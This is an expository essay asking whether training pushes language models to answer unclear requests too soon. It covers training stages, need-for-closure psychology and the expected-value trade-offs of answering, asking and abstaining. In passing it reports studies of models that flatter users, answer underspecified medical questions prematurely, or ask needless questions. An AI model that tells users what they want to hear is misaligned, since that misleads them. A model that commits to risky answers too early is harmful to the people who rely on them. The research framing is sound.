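# Do training pressures push language models toward premature closure under ambiguity?

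## How language models are trained and how they can respond to an unclear request

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is given the text so far, picks one, adds it, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further so that the continuation is a useful reply to a user. A user's request often has more than one sensible meaning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) attributes this to people's habit of leaving out whatever seems obvious to them, even when the receiver could reasonably read the request in several ways.

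Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, give the example "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" The New York Giants play football, the San Francisco Giants play baseball, and the right answer depends on which team the user follows. An assistant can do any of the following:

- answer for one team without mentioning the other;
- answer for one team and state the assumption ("taking you to mean the baseball team");
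- answer for both teams;
- ask a clarifying question, meaning a question whose reply would change the answer (here, "Which Giants?");
- look for more evidence, for instance in earlier messages, where the user may have mentioned a pitcher;
- abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the information does not support one.

None of these responses is best in every case. A silent guess is the fastest and will often be right, but when it is wrong the user may never find out, because a year alone doesn't show which team the answer is about. Stating the assumption fixes this with a few extra words. A clarifying question adds an extra turn for the user, even when the guess would have been correct. Answering for both teams takes two sentences here, but covering every reading would be impractical if there were twenty. In the method from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*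 (2025), the model writes out up to five plausible readings as precise, self-contained questions and answers each one. The model is instructed to give readings that lead to meaningfully different answers, so a difference in wording alone should not produce a second answer.

Stating an assumption is riskier when the work is longer, because a user who rejects the assumption after reading ten pages has wasted far more time than one who rejects an assumption about a baseball team. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied three deep research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The study removed details from research questions and sorted the agents' behaviour into asking, stating an assumption, and answering with no sign of having recognized the gap. In three of four conditions, reports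 with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. This does not prove that stating an assumption does harm, since, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the gaps the agents missed may have been the mild ones.

Wen and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can supply. For example, a web search can't establish which Giants a user meant.

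Researchers define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models abstain when they should, counts any response that does not directly answer the question. This includes "I don't know" and can include replies that express uncertainty or give only a partial answer, so its abstention rate combines several of the responses listed above. In medical settings, a model can also escalate by sending the user to someone who can examine the problem, for example at an emergency department. Refusing for safety reasons is a separate matter, because a dangerous request can be clear.

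### Kinds of unclear or unanswerable question

The best response depends heavily on what is wrong with the question.

| Kind | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the request or the evidence supports two or more readings that call for different answers | "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" | A word from the user, or a clue in the conversation |
| Underspecification: a detail is absent without which no single answer is right | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | The dog's weight |
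| False premise: the question assumes something untrue | "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | A correction: she won two |
| Unknown answer: nobody has established the answer | "Who was Jack the Ripper?" | Nothing; the accurate reply is that nobody knows |
| The model's own ignorance: an answer exists, but the model does not have it | "At what price did Nvidia shares close yesterday?" | Looking it up |

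An assistant can sometimes answer a question and ask for a missing detail in the same reply. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog but doesn't state its weight. The assistant can give the rule (5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog) and ask what the dog weighs.

Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish missing context from unclear intent. They add categories for subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal viewpoint, and for questions about events after the model's training data ends, which are one form of the model's own ignorance. They warn that their categories overlap. Huang and colleagues use "underspecified" more broadly, for any question that can't be interpreted without missing context. Their four types are a missing component ("what's the capital?", with no country), an ambiguous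 word or reference ("the Giants"), an unspecified perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily) and an unspecified standard (the "best" smartwatch).

Huang and colleagues had a language model label the questions in four widely used question-answering tests. The share it marked as underspecified ranged from 16% in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, to 53% in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions. These shares are rough, because the labelling model agreed with existing annotations only about 74% of the time. A classifier with that error rate could flag 16% of a set that contained no underspecified questions. Some of its labels also look wrong. It flagged a question about the disease that killed Franz Liszt's father because accounts of the father's death disagree, but the questioner could not resolve that disagreement by adding detail to the question.

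Other labels are well justified. "Who is the richest club in the championship?" doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is reasonable if "the championship" means the English second division, where Leicester has played in recent years. The answer key listed Manchester City. When Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite the flagged questions to add the missing details, GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA, one of the four tests, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so the gain is an upper bound on what clearer questions would bring.

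### The stages of training

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training sequence that begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to predict each next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. This formula rewards accurate prediction of existing text and does not measure whether a response meets a user's needs. A pretrained model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

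Supervised fine-tuning trains this text predictor to reply to users. Developers collect example conversations, around a million in a large open recipe, and train the model on them with the same penalty as before, usually applied only to the assistant's words. The model lowers the penalty by matching the example response token by token. It therefore learns to handle unclear requests as the examples do, whether by guessing or by asking.

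Preference optimization replaces the model answer with a comparison. People, or another model, look at two or more responses to the same prompt and rank them. In the older version of the method, developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single score. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

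P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing. The score of a reply like "I can't tell from this" therefore depends on how such replies ranked against the alternatives. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far as it seeks higher scores, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

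Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods favor the responses that judges preferred, which are not necessarily the correct ones.

In the standard set-up, Lambert explains, the training program treats a prompt and its response as a complete episode, and the response does not determine the next prompt. A clarifying question therefore receives its score before any user has replied. A judge who anticipates the reply may still prefer the question, but the score does not include the better answer that the reply would have made possible. Developers can train on whole conversations instead, but this requires a more complicated set-up.

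Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the newest of the main training stages. The model earns a reward for correct final answers to problems a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The simplest scheme, binary grading, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A reply that asks for a missing detail contains no final answer, so it gets 0, the same as a mistake. Lambert and colleagues coined the stage's name in 2024 for Tülu 3, an open model trained this way on only about 10,000 prompts. For R1, the model that made the method famous, DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on this stage, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. The stage's share of processor time has grown quickly since.

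In 2026 the stages are less sequential than this account suggests. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train a final model to imitate all of them. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. A habit in the final model could have come from any of those training runs. Outside researchers can trace a habit to a stage only if the developer has published the model as it stood after each one, as Tülu 3's developer did. Tülu 3 is therefore still useful as evidence, although it is fairly old and small.

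### Where "premature closure" comes from

The term "premature closure" reached language models from medicine. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, asked physicians, residents and medical students to draw up complete problem lists from three case abstracts, and found that premature closure was frequent. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. It defined premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. It found that premature closure was the most common single cause of the errors and that inadequate knowledge was an uncommon one.

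For a long time researchers inferred premature closure from the errors it was supposed to explain. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it by timing 58 medical students as they read case descriptions. Some descriptions contained a striking but misleading detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a patient whose real problem was cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the beginning, the average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 (out of 1) and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 with no significant change in reading time. These results fit the idea that readers pay less attention to later information once they have an early hypothesis. They could also mean that students kept reading mainly to confirm their first guess. The instructions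 had also told students to work fast and that first impressions are often correct. Al Essa and colleagues put more weight on knowledge than the 2005 study did. They think physicians who know which findings distinguish similar diseases are much harder to mislead.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, extend the term from medicine to language models. They use it for cases where a model gives an answer or clinical guidance when clarification, abstention, escalation or refusal would have been safer. This usage is broader than the medical one. It includes compliance with unsafe instructions, and one of their tests removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question, leaving the model no sound alternative to consider.

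In the 1940s, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, a psychologist who studied prejudice, wrote about premature closure in people who find ambiguity hard to bear. Later psychologists described a need for closure, which is the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. It leads people to seize on early information and then stick to the conclusion they reach. A language model could behave similarly without any such desire if its training had rewarded committing to an answer.

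The question is whether rewarding language models for decisive answers gives them a general bias toward committing to an answer when a request is unclear, even when asking, checking or holding back would work better on average. If it does, it also matters whether they stick to that answer when later evidence counts against it.

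## Seizing and freezing: the need for closure in people

There is always another source to check or explanation to consider, but anyone who has to act must at some point treat the question as settled. Arie Kruglanski, a social psychologist at the University of Maryland, has studied why people sometimes do this too soon. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) set out the best-known form of the theory, which treats the need for closure as both a lasting trait that varies between people and a state that a situation can bring about in anyone.

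### A wish for any answer

Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, illustrates the need for closure with an exam result. A college admissions officer wants to know an applicant's SAT score, whatever it is. The applicant's mother wants to hear that the score was high. The officer has a need for closure in the sense used here, while Kruglanski calls the mother's wish a need for specific closure. The officer will stop looking after a low score as readily as after a high one, but the mother will accept a high score at once and question a low one. A bias toward flattering answers, or toward any other particular kind of answer, is therefore not a need for closure in this sense.

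The need for closure ranges from a strong wish for an answer to a strong wish to avoid one. Someone whose two friends have quarrelled may prefer not to decide who was right, because either verdict could end a friendship. In Kruglanski's account, a person's position on this scale depends on the benefits they see in having an answer and the drawbacks they see in going without one. A deadline makes an answer more valuable. Noise, tiredness, alcohol or a dull task makes further thinking less pleasant, as does finding the task hard. Growing up with parents who admire firm opinions can make a person value having them. Fear of making a serious mistake, which Kruglanski calls the fear of invalidity, makes people hold off.

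Kruglanski and Webster derive the effects of the need for closure from two tendencies. Urgency, the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, produces seizing, in which a person takes up the first information that could yield an answer. Permanence, the inclination to keep an answer for as long as possible, produces freezing, in which a person holds to the answer and discounts later evidence against it. Kruglanski assumes that people do not notice either tendency. Someone who stops early feels they have considered about the right amount. They may even be more confident than someone who thought for longer, because fewer rival explanations have occurred to them.

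### Where seizing turns into freezing

People with a strong need for closure should welcome anything that might give them an answer while they don't have one. They become closed-minded once they come to regard a guess as fact, a change Kruglanski calls crystallization. The theory therefore makes the unusual prediction that the same pressure will make people easier to persuade before crystallization and harder to persuade after it.

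Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested this in 1993 with a mock jury, which Kruglanski describes in his book. Each participant read about a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company. Half of them also received a legal analysis that clearly favoured one side, which gave them grounds for a firm opinion. Everyone then recorded a verdict and discussed the case with a supposed fellow juror, who was working for the experimenters and always argued the opposite side. A rickety computer printer clattered throughout for half the participants in each group.

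Without the legal analysis, participants in the noisy room moved further toward their partner's view than those in the quiet room and spent less time arguing. With the analysis, the noise made participants harder to persuade. The same pattern appeared in a second study, which left out the noise and compared people with high and low scores on the Need for Closure Scale, a questionnaire whose structure psychologists still dispute. Molden and Higgins add in *Motivated Thinking* that participants with a strong need for closure asked for an easily persuaded partner if they already had the analysis and for a highly persuasive one if they did not.

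In 2002, Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx looked for the same boundary in shoppers who chose repeatedly between brands of detergent or margarine in a simulated store. They placed crystallization at the point from which a shopper followed one rule, such as buying the cheapest brand, until the end. Shoppers with a high need for closure looked up more product information before that point than after it, while those with a low need showed no such change. Fewer of the low-need shoppers settled on a rule.

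### Time pressure and the fear of being wrong

This line of research began with experiments that predate the theory's present form. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three of them, with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. They varied whether participants had to hurry and whether participants expected someone to evaluate their judgment. They hypothesized that hurry would make people overlook alternatives and that the fear of being wrong would make them look again.

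When people hear several things about a stranger, the early items usually affect their impression more than the late ones, although the order doesn't indicate their importance. Psychologists call this the primacy effect, and it resembles what happened to the medical students who read a misleading detail at the start of a case. In an experiment on first impressions, Kruglanski and Freund found that time pressure made the effect larger and that having to answer for the judgment made it smaller.

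In another experiment, trainee teachers all graded the same composition by an eighth-grader. Some believed that the pupil's name was Blumenthal, which suggests a family from Europe, and others that it was Aboutbul, which suggests a family from the Middle East or North Africa. Israeli stereotypes of academic ability favoured pupils from European families. Kruglanski reports that the composition received 17 fewer points out of 100 under the name Aboutbul. The gap disappeared among graders who had no time pressure and expected others to evaluate their work.

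The remaining experiment used probabilities. An event with a 90% chance of happening has only about a 48% chance of happening seven times in a row (0.9^7 ≈ 0.478). People tend to start from the 90% and adjust downward too little, so they overestimate the chance of such chains. An event with a 10% chance has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in seven tries, but people stay too close to the 10% and underestimate it. Kruglanski and Freund asked participants which of two events was more likely, using pairs that invited these errors. Time pressure increased the errors and accountability reduced them. The task matters for the theory because it takes effort to correct the first number that comes to mind, even when no strangers or prejudice are involved.

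Freund, Kruglanski and Schpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, reproduced the first-impressions result three times with different methods. In two of the experiments, a mistake would hurt the person being judged rather than the participant. The primacy effect still shrank, so people will reconsider a first impression even when they don't fear for their own reputation.

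Kruglanski co-authored every replication of the first-impressions result that his book lists, which makes evidence from other groups more valuable. In one such study, from 1989, Jamieson and Zanna recruited people known to hold negative views of women in management and showed them equivalent résumés from men and women. These participants marked the women down more under time pressure.

### Whatever comes to mind first

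People sometimes seize on the latest information rather than the first, as Richter and Kruglanski showed in 1998. Their participants rated the grammar of 20 sentences about a job candidate named Phil, ten flattering and ten unflattering, and learned only afterwards that they had to say what they thought of him. They had to judge him from memory, and the latest sentences were the easiest to recall. Time pressure gave those sentences more weight, and a request for accuracy removed the effect.

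Chiu, Hong, Menon and Morris found a similar dependence on what is readily available when they compared Chinese and American participants in 1999. Participants read about either a single bull or a whole herd that broke out of an enclosure and hit a farmer. Without much time pressure, the two nationalities gave similar explanations. Under high time pressure, the Americans put more weight on the animal's own character when it was one bull, and the Chinese put more weight on the group's character when it was the herd. Both nationalities fell back on the kind of explanation most readily available in their culture. This is good evidence that time pressure affects when people stop looking for an answer and has little to do with which answer they prefer.

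### Tiredness, boredom and praise for decisiveness

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, studied fatigue instead of time pressure. Psychology students played a personnel manager making a hiring decision. Some took part before or after an ordinary class and others straight after a long final examination. They saw a list of documents about the candidate, with page counts, and chose what they wanted to read before forming a view. The tired students asked for fewer pages, and the first things they learned about the candidate had more influence on their impressions. When the experimenters told students that they would be accountable for their impressions, the difference between tired and rested students disappeared.

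That last result is evidence against the idea that the students were simply too exhausted to think, because a warning about accountability could not then have restored their performance. But it doesn't prove that fatigue affected them by making them want to stop. A tired person may think less well and, with a good enough reason, make up for it by trying harder. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that fatigue might have depleted the students' mental capacity.

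Other experiments raised the value of an answer without making thinking any harder. In 1987 Mayseless and Kruglanski asked people to identify faint, hard-to-read digits flashed on a screen. Participants could repeat the flash as often as they liked. A group first told that intelligent people form clear, unambiguous opinions took the fewest looks. A neutral group took more, and a group told to be accurate and offered extra course credit for getting nine of ten digits right took the most. In a companion experiment, participants tried to identify everyday objects in close-up photographs taken from odd angles. Those told that intelligent people form clear opinions came up with fewer possibilities than the neutral group.

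These are the closest of the human experiments to rewarding a language model for decisive answers, because they changed the value of being definite. One weakness is that participants who hear that clever people are decisive may act decisively to look clever, without feeling any wish for an answer. This matters less for the question about language models, because the behaviour would be the same either way.

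In 1993, Webster tested how boredom affects people's judgments of what a speaker really thinks. Participants heard a speech against student exchange programmes and judged the speaker's real opinion. People generally assume that speakers mean what they say, even when the speakers had little choice of what to say. Some participants expected to watch a comedy next, which made the present task seem dull, while others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics. Compared with a neutral group, those expecting the comedy made the usual mistake more often, and those expecting the lecture made it less often. In a further study, Webster first suggested to participants that people in experiments often write whatever they think the experimenter wants. The bored participants then leaned toward that explanation instead, provided that the writer's real opinion left both explanations open.

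### Threat

The effect of threat is harder to predict than that of noise or a deadline. Older theories of closed-mindedness, including Frenkel-Brunswik's, treated anxiety and threat as central. Kruglanski treats them as one cause among many. If uncertainty itself makes a person anxious, an answer brings relief, so the person will want one sooner. But often the threat comes from a particular answer, and then people keep looking.

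In 1992, Ditto and Lopez studied how people respond to unwelcome results, using a medical test for a condition they had invented. Participants told they had an enzyme deficiency took longer to decide that the test was finished than those told they did not. In another version, everyone tested positive for the enzyme, but some heard that it protected against pancreatic disease and others that it made the disease more likely. Those given the bad news listed a greater number of recent irregularities in their lives that might have spoiled the test. Threat therefore made people search longer and come up with more alternative explanations, the opposite of what time pressure does.

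In some other experiments, threat appears to produce freezing. Fein and Spencer found in 1997 that people who had just failed at a task judged a Jewish job applicant less competent, while people who had just succeeded did not. In 1990 Greenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues found that Christians who had been thinking about their own death rated a Jew lower relative to a fellow Christian. Kruglanski classes both results under specific closure, because looking down on someone else restores a damaged sense of worth. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if failure or thoughts of death had made people want any quick verdict, since a stereotype is the quickest one available. The experiments therefore don't show whether threat raises the need for closure as such. A cleaner test would threaten people and then ask them to judge something unrelated to the threat or their self-esteem,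 such as the number of craters in an aerial photograph.

### Less willing to think, or less able?

People in a noisy room with little time may make hasty judgments because they want to stop thinking or because they think less well. Roets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, measured both effort and performance to separate these explanations. They induced a need for closure with noise and time pressure, compared people who scored high and low on a questionnaire, and varied the difficulty of the task.

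Noise and time pressure reduced effort, as the theory predicts, but they also made people perform worse. A high score on the questionnaire did not have both effects. Roets and colleagues concluded that noise and time pressure also use up mental resources. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) point out in *Two routes to closure* that performance fell even on the easy versions of the task, where a loss of motivation alone would have done less harm.

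Kruglanski replies that reduced cognitive capacity makes thinking more laborious, which makes people want to stop. Reduced capacity would then be a cause of the need for closure rather than a rival explanation. But almost any result would fit this account. In one experiment in his book, participants had to remember an eight-digit number while judging a stranger, which he says raises the need for closure. In another, participants had to count letters while reading an evaluation of themselves, and he attributes the effect to reduced cognitive capacity. Both tasks burden the mind in much the same way, so his account needs further evidence to show whether such a burden affects motivation or ability.

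Some of that evidence comes from the experiments on boredom and on praise for clear opinions, which impose no noise and no deadline. The second mock-jury study also found the reversal between easy and hard persuasion without using printer noise. Together, these studies are good evidence that a motive exists, but they do not show how much of a deadline's effect is due to that motive.

Kossowska and colleagues addressed the dispute by testing ability. They gave 111 students in Kraków the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears and try to ignore what the word says. Almost everyone slows down when the word "red" appears in blue ink. Some students worked under a time limit of unknown length, with a warning that overrunning it would mean an extra task. Others were told that people with a high IQ respond quickly and don't analyse things deeply. The comparison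 groups were told to work carefully. Conflicting words slowed the pressured students by 123 milliseconds, compared with 166 for the comparison groups, and accuracy did not suffer. If pressure just made people think worse, the conflicting words should have slowed the pressured students more.

This result is weaker than it looks, because neither kind of pressure produced a statistically reliable reduction until Kossowska and colleagues combined the two groups. The Stroop task also rewards people for ignoring information, so narrower attention could help them there but cause a physician to overlook a symptom and miss the disease.

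An earlier experiment by Bukowski, von Hecker and Kossowska, which Kossowska and colleagues summarize, suggests that deadlines and motives affect reasoning differently. Participants had to work out the relations between people from a series of statements. An external time limit hurt them most when the decisive statement came late, because they stopped reasoning before they had used it. When the experimenters instead emphasized the value of quick reasoning, the position of the statement mattered less, and participants relied on information that matched what they already believed.

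High confidence is also an unreliable sign of a need for closure. Kruglanski cites studies in which noise, boredom and time pressure made people more certain of their judgments, which fits the idea that they had thought of fewer alternatives. But *Need for cognition and external information search* reports a Dutch experiment in which 90 people gathered information before making a decision. Time pressure made them work faster and feel less confident, which may be a sensible response to knowing they had been rushed.

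Molden and Higgins write that a wish to be accurate makes people consider more information only if they have the capacity to do so. In experiments by Pendry and Macrae, people with depleted mental resources fell back on stereotypes even when they had a reason to be accurate. Sanbonmatsu and Fazio found that time pressure cancelled the benefit of wanting to be accurate. People who are accountable to an audience whose views they know may adjust their opinion to please it instead of examining the evidence.

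### When the need for closure means more work

A need for closure can increase effort as well as reduce it, so it is not only laziness. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016) collects examples. In one, people had to say which artist had made a drawing, and those with a high need for closure searched harder than others when they had no good basis for a first guess. In another, shoppers with a high need for closure looked for less information only if they knew the product and already had an opinion of it.

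Sankaran, Szumowska and Kossowska (2017), in *When the going gets tough, the tough get going*, argue more generally that the need for closure can raise effort as well as lower it. The effect depends largely on whether there is an easy way to reach an answer and on how important the task is. A person who wants certainty will use a stereotype if it provides that certainty, but may work hard to escape the uncertainty if nothing easy is available.

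This fits the theory but makes it harder to test, because a strong need for closure could lead to either a short search or a long one. Researchers can't interpret the length of a search unless they know beforehand whether the person already had an answer or an easy way to get one.

### The pattern to test for

No single behaviour identifies a need for closure. People stop early for good reasons too, for instance because more evidence would not change their decision, and they can overlook late information through plain inattention. The experiments point to a combination of four effects that would be difficult to explain in another way:

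- People settle early. When an easy answer is available, they take fewer looks, request fewer documents or list fewer possibilities than the question deserves, and the answer they choose changes with whatever comes to mind first.
- They then hold on. The same piece of evidence moves them less after they have settled than before. Experimenters can check this by presenting identical evidence in two different orders and comparing the final judgments.
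- Pressure strengthens both tendencies. This should be true of pressures that leave the ability to think intact, such as boredom or praise for decisiveness, and not only of noise and deadlines.
- Costly errors weaken them. When a mistake would have serious consequences and there is enough time to think, people search for longer and are readier to change their minds. If higher stakes make no difference, a lack of ability becomes the likelier explanation.

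## When an answer comes too soon: a definition and the argument to be tested

An answer is premature if asking, checking or holding back had a higher expected value, given the information available at the time. Confidence alone can't show this, because the expected value also depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer can reasonably give it in a pub quiz, but doing so in a pharmacy would be reckless because a mistake could injure a patient.

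### Answering, asking and abstaining

Suppose the favoured reading of a request is right with probability p. Count a right answer as a gain of 1, a wrong answer as a loss of L, and "I don't know" as 0. A clarifying question costs the user c in time and patience. Assume for now that the reply always settles the matter. Then:

- answering is worth p − (1 − p)L;
- asking is worth 1 − c;
- abstaining is worth 0.

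If there is nobody to ask, the model should answer only when p − (1 − p)L is above zero, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

Wang, Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% when L is 9 and to 99% when L is 99. When L is 0, as in binary grading, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

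In the question about the Giants, suppose that L = 1, the conversation so far makes baseball 60% likely, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. Answering for the baseball team is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while asking is worth 0.9. Answering is therefore premature, even in the 60% of cases where the guess is right.

Suppose instead that the user has been talking about pitchers, which makes baseball 95% likely, and is driving, which raises the penalty for asking a question to 0.15. Answering is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and asking is worth 0.85, so the question is unnecessary.

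When answering is better than abstaining, asking is better than answering if (1 − p)(1 + L) is greater than c. The left side is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call it expected regret, the average loss from acting now rather than with full information. Expected regret grows with the stakes. If right and wrong answers both counted for ten times as much in the second case, answering would be worth 9.0 and asking 9.85, so asking would no longer be needless and would become the better choice.

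People follow this rule only roughly. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked about 120 people how likely they would be to ask a question before carrying out a request, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Having two possible actions instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but a third added nothing. More serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about 4 points.

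L and c depend on the user's situation, and users rarely state them, so a model's ordinary behaviour is hard to judge. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a Google model, became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below 38.6%. That threshold is correct if the loss from a wrong answer is about 0.63 times the gain from a right one, and too low if the loss and gain are equal. Researchers need to state the payoffs before they can call such a threshold a fault.

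The same comparison applies to answering for several readings at once. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to maximize accuracy minus a penalty for each question and each word of the answer. Covering a second reading is worthwhile if it adds more accuracy than the penalty for the extra words takes away. Because a conversation in which the model happens to guess correctly can earn the highest score, they selected the course of action that did best on average across all the readings.

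### When the reply may not settle the matter

Users sometimes answer vaguely, or don't know the answer themselves. Let s be the probability that the reply settles the matter, and suppose that otherwise it leaves the model where it was. Asking is then worth

s + (1 − s)V − c,

where V is the value of the best choice without a reply. In the 60% case V is 0.2, so a question with an even chance of success is worth 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5. That still beats answering at once. Only when the chance of success falls below one in eight does the question stop being worth its cost.

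A question can also reduce uncertainty without being worth asking, because the reply may shift the probabilities but leave the best action unchanged. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives the general rule. A question's value is the average value of the best action after each possible reply, weighted by how likely that reply is, minus the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. Suppose a reply would leave baseball at either 55% or 70%. With L = 1, the model would answer for the baseball team in both cases, so the reply adds nothing and the question wastes the user's time.

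Asking too many questions is also a fault. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with simulated users, some of whom give uncertain, contradictory or off-topic replies. Its scoring penalizes a model both for choosing the wrong interpretation and for asking questions that don't help.

### Other faults that look the same

Premature closure describes a decision, and several faults can lead to such a decision. One possible cause is closure-seeking, a bias toward committing to an answer that recurs across tasks.

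Overconfidence means overestimating p. In the 60% case, a model would answer if it believed its guess was more than 95% likely to be correct. A model that judged the odds correctly would also answer if it treated committing as worth an extra 0.7 or more. A single answer can't distinguish the two, but a statement of confidence helps. Wang and colleagues gave models very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, and asked for both a decision and a confidence level. With a penalty of 10 or more, the rule requires confidence of at least 91% to answer. Qwen3-Next-Think reported 94% on average, although most of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence accounts for much of its answering. GPT-5-nano reported 51% on average, but its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Overconfidence can't explain that unless, as Wang and colleagues allow,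 the confidence a model reports differs from whatever guides its decision.

Hallucination, the invention of false content, is easier to distinguish from premature closure when every available answer is true. Berant and colleagues give the example "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's team or the women's. A model that correctly gives the men's total has invented nothing, but its answer may still be premature. Another model could ask which team the user means and then make up the number. The two faults overlap when a model invents an answer to a question it should have declined.

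Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, favours a particular conclusion, as the applicant's mother did, rather than definite conclusions in general. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave three models from early 2025 a set of ambiguous social situations and judged that only 9 of 72 replies preserved the uncertainty. In 20 replies the model built the user's suspicion into a firm account, and in 9 it replaced that suspicion with an equally firm opposite account. Yuan and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

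Their evidence is suggestive, but one of their examples shows how hard the separation is. A student worried that a teacher didn't think much of them, and Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it". That contradicts the student, but it is also the reassurance a worried student would like. A better test would involve users with no stake in the answer. The count of 9 may also be too low, because the coding was strict. When a friend had not repaid a debt, Gemini recommended a gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues coded this as settling the matter, although talking to the friend is a good way to find out.

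A model will also answer at once if it fails to detect the second reading. In an example from Handler and colleagues, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with almost no context. Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses in detail and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. When instructed to seek missing context and escalate where necessary, it mentioned the possible causes briefly and put a medical evaluation first. The model could therefore respond more cautiously to the same facts. But the instructions may have helped it detect that context was missing, rather than made it more likely to wait once it had detected this.

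The same uncertainty affects their broader results. The five models answered prematurely on an average of 81% of underspecified questions with no obvious danger, compared with 19% of underspecified urgent ones. The models may notice missing context more easily when symptoms are alarming, or they may treat an error as minor when there is no obvious danger. Handler and colleagues also included a control, without which a model that always asked would look ideal. On questions with enough context for a direct answer, the models asked or escalated only about 3.5% of the time, with or without the safety instructions.

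A sensible default with the assumption stated is not a fault, even when p is fairly low. In the 60% case, suppose the model says that it means the baseball team, and a user who meant football can correct it and get the right answer, with 0.2 deducted for the correction. A wrong first guess then gains 0.8 instead of losing 1. Answering is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 from asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison. When simulated users could correct its answers, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. The argument fails for actions that users can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and for errors that they won't notice.

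### The argument in four premises

The case that training makes language models closure-seeking rests on four premises:

1. Training rewards favour committing. On unclear requests, they score a definite answer above a question or abstention that would have served the user better.
2. These rewards change behaviour, so a model commits more often after training than it did before.
3. The change extends beyond the trained tasks and follows the human pattern: models settle early and hold on, do both more under pressure, and do both less when errors are costly.
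4. None of the look-alikes explains the change better.

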